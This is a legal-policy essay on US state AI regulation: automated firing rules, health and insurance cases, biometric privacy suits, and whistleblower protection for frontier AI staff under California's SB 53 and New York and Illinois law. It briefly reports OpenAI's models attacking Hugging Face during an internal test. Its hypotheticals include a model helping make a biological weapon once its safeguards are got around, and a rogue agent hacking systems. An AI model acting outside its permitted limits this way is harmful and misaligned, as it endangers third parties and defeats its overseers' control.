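Less than two weeks after those rules took effect, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would have required employers to involve a human whenever they used automated systems to discipline or fire staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Newsom shared McNerney's concerns but thought the bill was too broad. He also said it duplicated existing regulation and could harm businesses, according to Fisher Phillips'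 *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labour leaders told Newsom his decisions on this and other AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September, along with six of the eight other AI bills the unions wanted.

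From 1 July 2027, Californian employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the system was the main basis for a decision, a human must review and corroborate that decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, 2026). The employer must also give the employee written notice and, on request, a description of the personal data that the system mainly used.

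The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that workers lost the right to sue for damages and the right to a copy of the previous 12 months of their data. The legislature also removed references to "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a gig worker off from an app. Under the final law, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. (PAGA, which lets employees sue for Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf, may give workers an indirect route.)

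So California has also chosen mainly public enforcement, but its version should work better than New York City's. Rejected applicants may not know that software scored them, whereas California's written notice tells employees who lose their jobs that an automated system was involved. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who assert these rights. A $500 penalty won't deter a large company by itself, but CDF Labor Law notes that the Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement.

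### Health care and insurance

Texas relied on its deceptive trade practices law, not an AI statute, in an early and widely cited state case against a health care AI company. In September 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given it patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious false statements, of less than one in 100,000. Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and that advertising it broke the deceptive trade practices law.

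Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain to customers for five years how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises, and to warn them about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Paxton did not have to prove that the software had injured a patient, so he could act earlier than a malpractice lawyer could have. But the settlement set no minimum accuracy, so a company can satisfy rules of this kind by making a more modest claim about the same software.

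Other health rules apply to care providers. One of the bills Newsom signed in September 2026 requires that licensed health workers remain the decision makers in clinical settings, according to Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026). Newsom vetoed two other bills on AI in health care that unions had supported.

In one of the leading insurance cases, the families of two deceased policyholders sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the insurer had used a program called nH Predict, from its subsidiary naviHealth, to cut off payment for nursing care too early. They claimed that patients who appealed these refusals won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth said the program did not make coverage decisions.

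In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the breach-of-contract claim continue because the insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. If the families' figures are right, most people do not challenge a refusal even when they would probably win. Rejected job applicants have much less information than these patients did.

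Colorado relies less on individuals to notice a problem. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and since November 2023 life insurers have had to document how they control these systems and report to the state's insurance regulator. Colorado does not require independent audits, but insurance regulators can examine a company's records and restrict its licence, neither of which SB 53 provides for.

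### When individuals can sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best test of private enforcement. A company must get written consent before it collects a person's fingerprints, face scans or similar data. If it does not, the person can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that claimants do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. This made large class actions practical, and lawyers have filed well over a thousand suits.

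In the largest early settlement, Facebook paid $650 million over software that recognised faces in users' photos. A judge approved the settlement in February 2021, and that November Facebook announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The company cited wider concerns about the technology, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason. A 2022 settlement with Clearview AI affected a product more directly. Clearview, which had built a facial recognition system from billions of online photos, agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

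Critics object that the payments can bear little relation to the harm. Many of the suits involved employees who clocked in with a fingerprint, often with no sign that anyone had stolen or misused the data. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle, a fast-food chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The legislature responded in 2024 by letting each person recover damages only once for repeated collection by the same method. Critics also object that lawyers take a large share of settlements and that companies keep some products out of the state. Sony, for example, does not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois.

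Public enforcement can also be very powerful once an official chooses to use it, which complicates the case for private suits. Texas's biometric law lets only the Attorney General sue, and for more than a decade none did. Paxton then sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2022 and obtained $1.4 billion two years later, more than twice the Illinois settlement. Still, private suits don't depend on an official's choice, and they also reach employers too small to interest an attorney general.

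### Could these laws bind a developer of frontier AI?

Rules for deployers give the state little control over how developers train or test models. Wright and colleagues explain that New York City regulated employers partly because it has authority over them but not over software companies based elsewhere. As a result, an employer's auditor often lacks access to the vendor's training data and the inner workings of the tool. A hospital or employer can refuse to buy an unsafe product, but it can't correct the product's design, and it has no role when a developer tests a model internally. Rules for outside deployers would therefore not have applied when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

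Most of these laws also depend on an identifiable victim, such as a rejected applicant or a patient whose insurer stops paying. A developer that skips a safety test may increase the risk to millions of people without injuring any of them. Illinois's biometric law shows that legislators can remove the need to prove harm, but only the person whose data the company took can sue. A law creating a similar right to enforce frontier safety rules would have to specify who could sue, perhaps employees, customers or any resident of the state.

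Some existing laws can nevertheless apply directly to developers, and consumer protection law is the most useful of them for serious AI risk. Paxton used it against a company that built its own software, and California is using its Unfair Competition Law similarly against OpenAI. A state can use it to challenge a developer's claims about testing and security before anyone suffers a catastrophic injury. It is weaker against a developer that makes few promises. That is one reason for frontier AI laws to require disclosures, since a company that must describe its safeguards can't avoid liability by saying nothing.

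Discrimination law can sometimes reach software suppliers too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that the hiring-software company Workday was liable for rejections by employers that used its software. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. California's 2025 regulations likewise cover agents that perform an employer's functions. The theory makes sense for a supplier whose product screens out applicants, but it is much harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that an employer adapts for hiring. Even if a claim against such a developer succeeded, the remedy would address discrimination but not the model's other dangers.

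Biometric privacy law binds developers that collect protected data themselves, as Clearview did. It could affect a frontier developer that analysed people's faces or voices without consent, but it could not stop the same developer from training a model with dangerous hacking abilities on lawfully collected data.

Ordinary negligence law covers a wider range of dangers, including damage from an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant was careless and that this caused the damage. To prove this, the victim of a rogue agent would probably need the developer's internal records or testimony from someone who worked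 there.

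## Whom do general state whistleblower laws protect, and for reporting what?

An employee who gives the state or a victim that kind of evidence may lose their job for it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists federal whistleblower laws for industries such as aviation, food, nuclear power and mining, but finds none for AI companies. People who work on frontier models therefore depend mainly on the general whistleblower statute of the state they work in. California's statute protects only people who report a breach of the law, while New York's and Illinois's also protect people who report a serious danger to the public.

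### What Californians can report, and to whom

Since 1984, Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code has protected employees who report lawbreaking to the government. The legislature extended it in 2003, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to people who refuse to break the law. In 2013 it added reports made inside a company, according to Justice Liu's California Supreme Court opinion in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023). The wording in force in 2026, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026), dates from a 2023 amendment.

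The section covers employees in every industry, public and private. Employers may not punish someone because they believe, even wrongly, that the person has made or may make a report. Nor may they punish an employee for whistleblowing in an earlier job, or because a relative blew the whistle. The rule on relatives could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

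The report must concern a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The violation need not be a crime, and the wording does not require that the employer commit it. A company's broken promise to the public does not count unless some law makes the promise binding. Employees may also refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law, but the clause on refusals does not mention reasonable belief, so an employee who is mistaken about the law takes a bigger risk by refusing than by reporting.

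An employee can take the information to any of the following:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- someone with authority over the employee, such as a manager;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The section also protects employees who testify or give information to a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. It does not list journalists, outside researchers or the general public. That could be a trap for AI staff, since one employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern. (The section also has an exception for trade secrets, which a later section covers.)

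The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation. An employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected if the belief was reasonable. Liu describes this as an objective test that excludes disagreements about discretionary decisions and policy choices. A researcher who thinks a release is reckless, but has no reason to think it is illegal, would probably fail the test.

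The 2023 ruling also established that employees are protected when they report something the recipient already knows. In 2014 a bartender at an Orange County nightclub complained to the owner about unpaid wages for three shifts. The owner fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had not "disclosed" anything, because the owner must already have known about the wages. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Liu reasoned that the lower court's approach would leave employees unprotected when they repeat a colleague's report, so investigators could lose corroborating evidence. Reporting a violation to the person responsible can also help, because that person may be well placed to correct it.

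At an AI company, a bad test result usually reaches several people, including the managers who decide whether to release the model. If the result shows a breach of the law, each employee who reports it is protected, even if the managers have already seen it.

### How an employee proves retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for whistleblowing, and they often have another reason to offer. *Lawson v. PPG* is the leading California case on such disputes. Wallen Lawson worked for PPG, a paint company, looking after its products in Lowe's stores. He claimed that a supervisor, Clarence Moore, had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and told Moore he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told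 Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later Moore and Moore's own supervisor recommended firing Lawson, and PPG fired him.

PPG had a plausible alternative explanation, since Lawson had often missed sales targets and his performance evaluation scores had fallen. The federal trial court applied the *McDonnell Douglas* test from discrimination law, under which an employee must eventually prove that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. The court found too little evidence of pretext and ruled for PPG without a trial.

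On appeal, the federal court asked the California Supreme Court which test applied. Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, answered for a unanimous court that section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets its own test, in two steps:

1. The employee must show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other harm.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had never made the disclosure.

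The first step is easier for employees than proving pretext. Lawson could satisfy it even if his sales figures were a genuine reason for firing him, as long as his complaints were another. He would still have to prove that PPG intended to retaliate. At the second step, PPG would have to meet a standard of proof well above "more likely than not". An employer with strong enough evidence can still win before trial. When PPG objected that the rule would send too many weak claims to trial, Kruger replied that this was a matter for the legislature.

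Suppose an AI company closes a safety team and dismisses a researcher who recently reported a violation to the Attorney General. If a manager chose that researcher partly because of the report, the first step is met. The company would then need convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. A list of planned dismissals drawn up before the report would help the company a great deal, but a general statement that its priorities were changing would help much less, especially if it kept other members of the team.

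If an employer retaliates within 90 days of a protected disclosure, California law also presumes in favour of the employee's claim, and the employer has to rebut the presumption. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) put this rule in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, not in section 1102.5. Section 98.6 forbids retaliation for any conduct that section 1102.5 protects, so a whistleblower can use the presumption, but would be wise to claim under both sections.

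The bill does not specify how strong the employer's rebuttal must be. The 90-day limit also means the presumption may not help an employee like Lawson, who was dismissed months after he complained. An employer could wait until the 91st day, and the employee would then have to prove the link without the presumption, under the two steps in section 1102.6.

### Reports of danger in New York and Illinois

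New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, used to be much weaker than California's. It protected employees who reported a danger only if the danger came from a breach of the law. The earlier text, in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, covered a violation that "creates and presents a substantial and specific danger". A 2003 decision, published on the legal database Leagle, required proof of an actual violation, so employees who reasonably but mistakenly believed the law had been broken were not protected.

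The legislature replaced that wording in 2021. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who reports an activity, policy or practice of the employer that the employee reasonably believes either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger no longer has to involve a breach of the law. A New York trial court quoted the same wording in *Cueto, Nicole vs. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025).

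Section 740 protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body, a term that covers courts, the police, government agencies, and members of Congress and state legislatures. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. There are several exceptions, including when there is an imminent and serious danger, or when the employee reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. California does not require employees to go to the company first.

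Illinois now takes a similar position. Its Whistleblower Act formerly protected employees who disclosed to the authorities what they had reasonable cause to believe was a violation of the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, in force since January 2025, added reports of a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" and reports made inside the company. The General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, which includes changes up to December 2025, keeps the word "or" between illegality and danger, so the danger need not involve a breach of the law.

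The amendments also replaced "reasonable cause to believe" with a "good faith belief". This may protect an honest employee whose belief a court would consider unreasonable, but the National Law Review noted that Illinois courts had not yet defined the phrase. Employees can report to the government without telling a supervisor first. They can also report to a senior officer or board member. The clause also covers a report to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, such as an outside evaluator, if that supervisor tells the employer about it.

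The three states also treat employers with mixed motives differently. In New York, an employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the employee's protected conduct, and section 740 does not require clear and convincing evidence of those grounds. Illinois allows the defence only if the employer acted "solely" on other grounds, so a company that dismissed someone partly for poor work and partly for a protected report would struggle to use it. Illinois also lets its Attorney General investigate and sue over retaliation, so a case doesn't always depend on the employee's willingness to go to court.

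### A dangerous model and no broken law

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an example that shows how the three states' laws differ. An employee who tests models for safety finds that one of them gives extremely effective help in making a biological weapon after a little work to get around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and the employee wants to warn the authorities.

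The table shows whether each state's general whistleblower statute would protect a person who works at the company, assuming the company has broken no law. This assumption is realistic even under SB 53, because the company may have published a framework that permits the release, followed it, and described the test result accurately.

| What the person does | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
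| Employee warns a state agency | No | Yes, but normally must tell a supervisor first | Yes |
| Employee warns a manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| Employee refuses to help with the release | No | Yes | No |
| Independent contractor warns a state agency | No | Yes, on the same terms, if the contractor has no employees | Only if the contractor counts as an employee |
| Employee tells a journalist | No | No | Probably not |

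If the company had offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, and one tester in each sent the same warning to a state agency, the general statutes could protect the testers in New York and Chicago and leave out the one in San Francisco. (SB 53 now protects some Californian safety staff who report this kind of danger.)

In New York the tester would probably be exempt from the rule about telling a supervisor, because the managers knew the result and released the model anyway. A written warning to a supervisor would still be sensible, since it creates a record and avoids a dispute about whether the exemption applies. New York also protects the employee who refuses to work on the release, but Illinois does not, because its refusal clause covers only activities that the employee believes would break a law, rule or regulation.

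The "yes" answers depend on a court agreeing that the danger is substantial and specific, or at least that the employee could properly believe so. The company would argue that nobody has built a weapon and that any harm depends on a future crime. The tester has a good reply, because the finding concerns one model, one kind of weapon and a repeatable result. An employee who warned only that AI is advancing too fast would have a much weaker case.

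Illinois also has a clause on disclosing "public corruption or wrongdoing." The clause does not list permitted recipients, so it might protect some people who speak to the press, but a private company's lawful release of a model does not fit the quoted phrase well.

The Californian tester may have one more option, a claim that judges in many states have created for employees whose dismissal violates a clearly established public policy. The claim doesn't require a statute that lists the employee's conduct, so it might cover a report that section 1102.5 leaves out. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI warn that employees find it hard to predict whether the claim will succeed. Wilson and colleagues found that 44 states recognise some form of the claim, but that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific violation of a statute.

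In California's *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts complained internally that his company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. Section 1102.5 did not cover internal complaints at the time, but the state's Supreme Court let him use the public policy claim because federal aviation rules established a clear policy on the safety of aircraft parts. The Illinois Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Wheeler v. Caterpillar* (1985), one of the cases in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Illinois Whistleblower Law*. It allowed a claim by a worker who had refused to break federal rules on handling radioactive material.

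Both workers could rely on detailed safety regulations for their industry. The AI tester could argue that laws against biological weapons establish an equally clear policy, but those laws do not specify which models a developer may release. New York employees cannot bring this claim, because the state's highest court refused to create it in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), so they have to rely on statutes such as section 740.

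### Why there must be a duty to break

The tester in California loses protection because the company had no legal duty to withhold the model. A statute like section 1102.5 helps the state enforce existing rules, and a new industry may have few of them. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies objected in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

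OpenAI employees tried to get around the problem in July 2024 with a complaint based on federal securities law. As Wilson and colleagues explain, the theory is that a company that breaks its public commitments on safety may have misled its investors, which is illegal. But this theory protects nobody at a company that made no commitments, and it gives companies a reason to promise less.

Legislators could create the same incentive by accident. In 2025 the expert group advising California's governor suggested in a draft report that whistleblowers might deserve protection for reporting risky conduct that violated company policy, even if it was legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected in their comments to the group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that companies would then have less reason to adopt strong safety policies. They recommended protecting reports of substantial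 and specific danger, as the federal statute for government employees does. Their objection still partly applies to SB 53, since a company that writes a vague framework leaves its employees with fewer breaches to report.

Still, new AI laws expand what the older whistleblower laws cover. Any California employee can report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5, as with any other state law. The same will be true in New York once its frontier AI law takes effect, because although that law has no whistleblower clause, section 740 already protects employees who report a violation of any law. In Illinois, the new AI act amends the Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports that a company has breached the AI act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

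Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack could have a similar effect. If a court agrees that OpenAI's tests were unlawful, employees at other developers who report similar tests will have a stronger claim to protection, because they will have better grounds for believing the tests are illegal. If OpenAI wins, that belief will be harder to defend as reasonable.

A danger standard avoids these problems, but employers fear that it turns ordinary disagreements about risk into legal disputes, and AI researchers disagree about risk constantly. A court-appointed lawyer in the nightclub case raised a similar fear about section 1102.5, and Liu answered that employees must have reasonable cause to believe that a law has been broken. A danger standard has no such requirement, so New York and Illinois courts have to rely on the words "substantial and specific" to screen out ordinary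 disagreements. The danger standard still seems the better choice for frontier AI, because a legislature cannot list every dangerous thing a new model might do.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

Frontier developers often use contractors for safety evaluations, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave badly). These contractors may be the first to find a dangerous capability, but California's law excludes them, which Institute for Law & AI researchers identify as a major gap. Wilson and colleagues recommend that whistleblower laws cover independent contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns.

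New York comes closest to this. Section 740 covers former employees, as well as individual contractors who do work for the employer's business and have no employees of their own. Illinois covers people who work on a contractual basis unless they are free from the company's control, work outside its usual business or outside its premises, and have an established trade or business of their own. A freelance red-teamer who works at a developer's office under its direction would probably count as an employee. A consultant who tests models for many clients from home might not, although testing models is arguably part of a developer's usual business.

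A contract's label does not determine whether someone is an employee in California either. Someone who works full time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. Section 1102.5 also applies to client employers, which are businesses that get workers through a labour contractor such as a staffing agency. An agency worker may therefore have a claim against the AI company as well as the agency, although a truly independent contractor has none. But a red-teamer who would have to sue to find out whether the law covers them may well keep quiet.

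Employees of a separate evaluation company may not be protected in New York or Illinois if they report the developer whose model they tested. Both states protect reports about the activities of "the employer", which for these employees is the evaluation company. In California, the violation does not have to be the employer's own, so section 1102.5 should prevent an evaluation company from firing an employee for reporting that a developer has broken the law.

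It does not stop the developer from ending its contract with the evaluation company, which might then lose its income and its access to unreleased models. Evaluators with few clients therefore have a reason to avoid offending them. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover independent contractors in every state, according to Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared it with California's law. But as he describes it, the bill covers individuals, so it might not protect an evaluation company from losing a contract.

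### When reporting danger is the job

Safety researchers' jobs require them to report problems. Lawyers sometimes call such reports duty speech, and employers have argued that they are ordinary work, not whistleblowing. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), holding that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

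California and New York reject the argument that reports made as part of an employee's job are unprotected. California's section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", and New York's section 740 has a similar phrase. The corresponding clauses in the Illinois act do not. They cover disclosures to any supervisor, which should include a test report, but a company there has more room to argue that routine reports fall outside the act.

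California's section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports that a model scored highly on a test of biological knowledge only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the result shows a violation of law. In New York, the same report could qualify for protection if the employee reasonably believes that the company's conduct creates the danger the report describes.

Duty speech, or reporting that is part of an employee's job, also complicates the question of what caused a dismissal. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would apply to almost any dismissal of a researcher who submits a protected report every month. The company can respond that it had received dozens of similar reports without objecting, which makes it less likely that the latest one led to the dismissal. The researcher's case would be stronger if the last report differed from the others, for example by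 telling managers that they were about to break a specific rule. For a safety researcher in California, that rule will often be one in SB 53.

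## What did California's frontier AI law add for employees?

SB 53 created legal duties about AI safety for frontier developers, which gave all their employees new breaches to report. It also let some safety staff report a grave danger even when nobody has broken the law, which California's general whistleblower statute does not allow. This second right covers far fewer people and applies only to dangers on a catastrophic scale.

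### Two tiers of protection

Employees' right to report a breach of SB 53 comes from California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. SB 53 confirms that employees outside safety roles keep that right.

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which lets some employees report a danger even when no law has been broken. The right belongs only to covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the text in AGORA, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a catastrophic risk that puts the public's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". Covered employees can also report breaches of SB 53 under this section.

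The San Francisco safety tester from the previous section works for a company that lawfully released a model that gives effective help in making a biological weapon. Section 1107.1 now protects the tester's warning to the Attorney General. The company could still argue that the model only repeats published material, because SB 53 excludes risks from information available elsewhere in a similar form. Section 1107.1 protects only disclosures, so it would not protect a tester for refusing to help with the release. A salesperson who reported the same result would have no protection under either section unless the company had broken a law.

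A covered employee can warn the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list omits the California Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their own incident reports there. Employees can still report a breach to that office under section 1102.5, which covers every government agency. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the act does not specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The second doubt matters little in practice, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority. Neither section expressly protects someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

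### What employees can now report

The Institute for Law & AI lists the main breaches that employees can report because of SB 53:

- The developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk.
- The developer fails to report a critical safety incident in time.
- A large frontier developer departs from its own safety framework, or changes it without publishing a justification.
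- The developer releases a new frontier model without a transparency report, or omits required information from the report.

Before SB 53, some false safety statements already violated consumer protection or securities law. SB 53 makes violations easier for employees to identify, because they can compare a published statement with an internal test result without having to work out whether the statement misled customers or investors.

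Unreported incidents are harder for employees to identify because developers' incident reports are confidential. An employee who knows about an incident may not know whether the company has reported it, but needs only reasonable cause to believe that it has not. This gives companies a reason to tell staff when they file a report, since an employee might otherwise take the same incident to the Attorney General.

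### The anonymous internal channel

Every large frontier developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. It works as follows:

1. A covered employee submits information without giving a name. The employee must believe in good faith that it indicates a breach of SB 53 or a danger of the kind that section 1107.1 covers.
2. Each month, the company updates the employee on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response.
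3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

Employees do not have to use this channel before going to the Attorney General. The channel's most useful feature is probably the quarterly report to the board, because a manager who ignores a warning would also have to hide it from the directors. However, SB 53 does not require the directors to act on the report.

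The act does not define a "reasonable" process. A company could have its own lawyers run the channel, although their duty is to the company, not the employee. It could also put an executive in charge who might later be the subject of a report. Nothing in the act expressly forbids a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that all employees can most likely use the channel to report a breach of the law, but it is unclear whether companies will give all of them access. Opening it to everyone would make individual reporters harder to identify.

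Another weakness is that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to have a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. Suppose an employee misreads a test log and honestly reports that a model is deceiving the company. A manager works out who sent the report and demotes them. The employee used the channel correctly, but has no such claim if a court finds the mistake unreasonable. A cautious employee may therefore wait for stronger evidence, when an early warning would have been more useful.

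In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large frontier developer. The number has probably risen as companies train bigger models. Employees of other companies may not know whether their employer has used enough computing power for section 1107.1 to apply.

### Who is a covered employee?

Nobody yet knows how many employees section 1107.1 covers. On a narrow reading, it covers only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. On a broad reading, it covers a large share of the company, including everyone with some responsibility for information security.

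The broad reading has good support in the text. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, once for the reports that companies must file and once for whistleblowers. The theft of model weights counts under the reporting definition only if it leads to death or injury, but under the whistleblower definition it also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. Security engineers are responsible for preventing such thefts, so they should qualify. Courts must also interpret the act liberally, in line with its purposes. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice dangerous behaviour is less certain to qualify, because noticing a risk is different from being responsible for it.

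Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices in the workplace or in writing every year. Unlike a workplace notice, a yearly letter requires the company to decide who should get one, and an employee who has received a letter would have useful evidence of being covered.

Section 1107.1, like section 1102.5, excludes independent contractors unless a court would treat them as employees. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to check that their contractors and service providers comply with the law, because California defines employment broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers.

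### Dangers that fall outside section 1107.1

SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an employee who believes that a model could kill 49 people, and do no other harm, has no right under section 1107.1 to report the danger. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold unprecedented, and New York's general statute has no such minimum.

The threshold depends on how much harm could foreseeably happen, not on the most likely number of victims, so it is less strict than it first appears. If a failure would probably kill 20 people but there is a material risk that it would kill 200, the employee can report it. The employee doesn't have to prove the number, since reasonable cause to believe is enough. But AI risks are new and hard to quantify, and an employee who has to estimate a death toll before speaking may decide to say nothing.

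The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in different places over a year, each death might be a separate incident and the total would not matter. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said at a legislative hearing in September 2025 that models had encouraged children to kill themselves and that this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". It probably does not, because the deaths are separate and encouraging suicide is hard to fit into the act's list of dangerous conduct.

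Cyberattacks count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Institute for Law & AI concludes that SB 53 excludes any attack that a human directs, however large. That is clearly right if a criminal guides the model throughout. It is more doubtful if the criminal tells the model to shut down a power grid and then leaves it to work alone, because the law refers to human supervision, not to who gave the order. According to the state, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face hack only from the victim, so that attack would probably count as unsupervised. An employee who had warned about it in advance would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an attack could do catastrophic damage.

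Reports of some dangers that do meet the definition of a catastrophic risk may also be unprotected. Section 1107.1 requires a danger to public health or safety, whereas a catastrophic risk can consist entirely of property damage. An attack that wiped out $2 billion of financial data without endangering anyone might therefore not qualify. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before the bill passed. Section 1107.1 does not protect an employee who reports a lawful military use of a model because they consider it catastrophically dangerous.

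The definition of a critical safety incident helps determine which employees are covered, but not what they may report. A security engineer may be covered because the job includes preventing the theft of model weights, yet have no right to warn the state that a theft is likely if the expected damage is $100 million. The engineer would need to show a breach of law. There may be one at a large frontier developer, which must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights and must follow that framework. Reporting a breach of the framework is therefore an important alternative for employees whose concerns fall below the catastrophic threshold.

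### What happens after a report

Section 1107.1 protects the person who makes a report, but SB 53 does not require anyone to act on it. If a covered employee reports a danger and the company has broken no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established that it has jurisdiction over such risks.

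The Attorney General may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after considering any risk to trade secrets or security. Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The state must refer hotline calls to an appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It must also keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI's claim that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore too broad. SB 53 itself exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and bars the Attorney General from compromising those employees' confidentiality in the yearly summary of the reports.

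Attorney General Rob Bonta may be able to use laws other than SB 53. In his lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, he argues that OpenAI's tests were a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on a breach of SB 53. If a court accepts that argument, a warning about a dangerous model that complies with SB 53 could give him grounds to sue. Until then, an employee who reports such a danger relies mainly on the state's ability to persuade the company.

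In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch object that the act puts too much responsibility on individual employees. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to alert the state to a specific danger in a released model until there has been an incident. Before then, an employee who knows of the danger must decide whether to risk their job by reporting it. Ganz and Koch suggest that the Office of Emergency Services could reduce this burden by requiring companies to submit detailed assessments. However, the act gives the office no general power to require them, so this would probably need new legislation.

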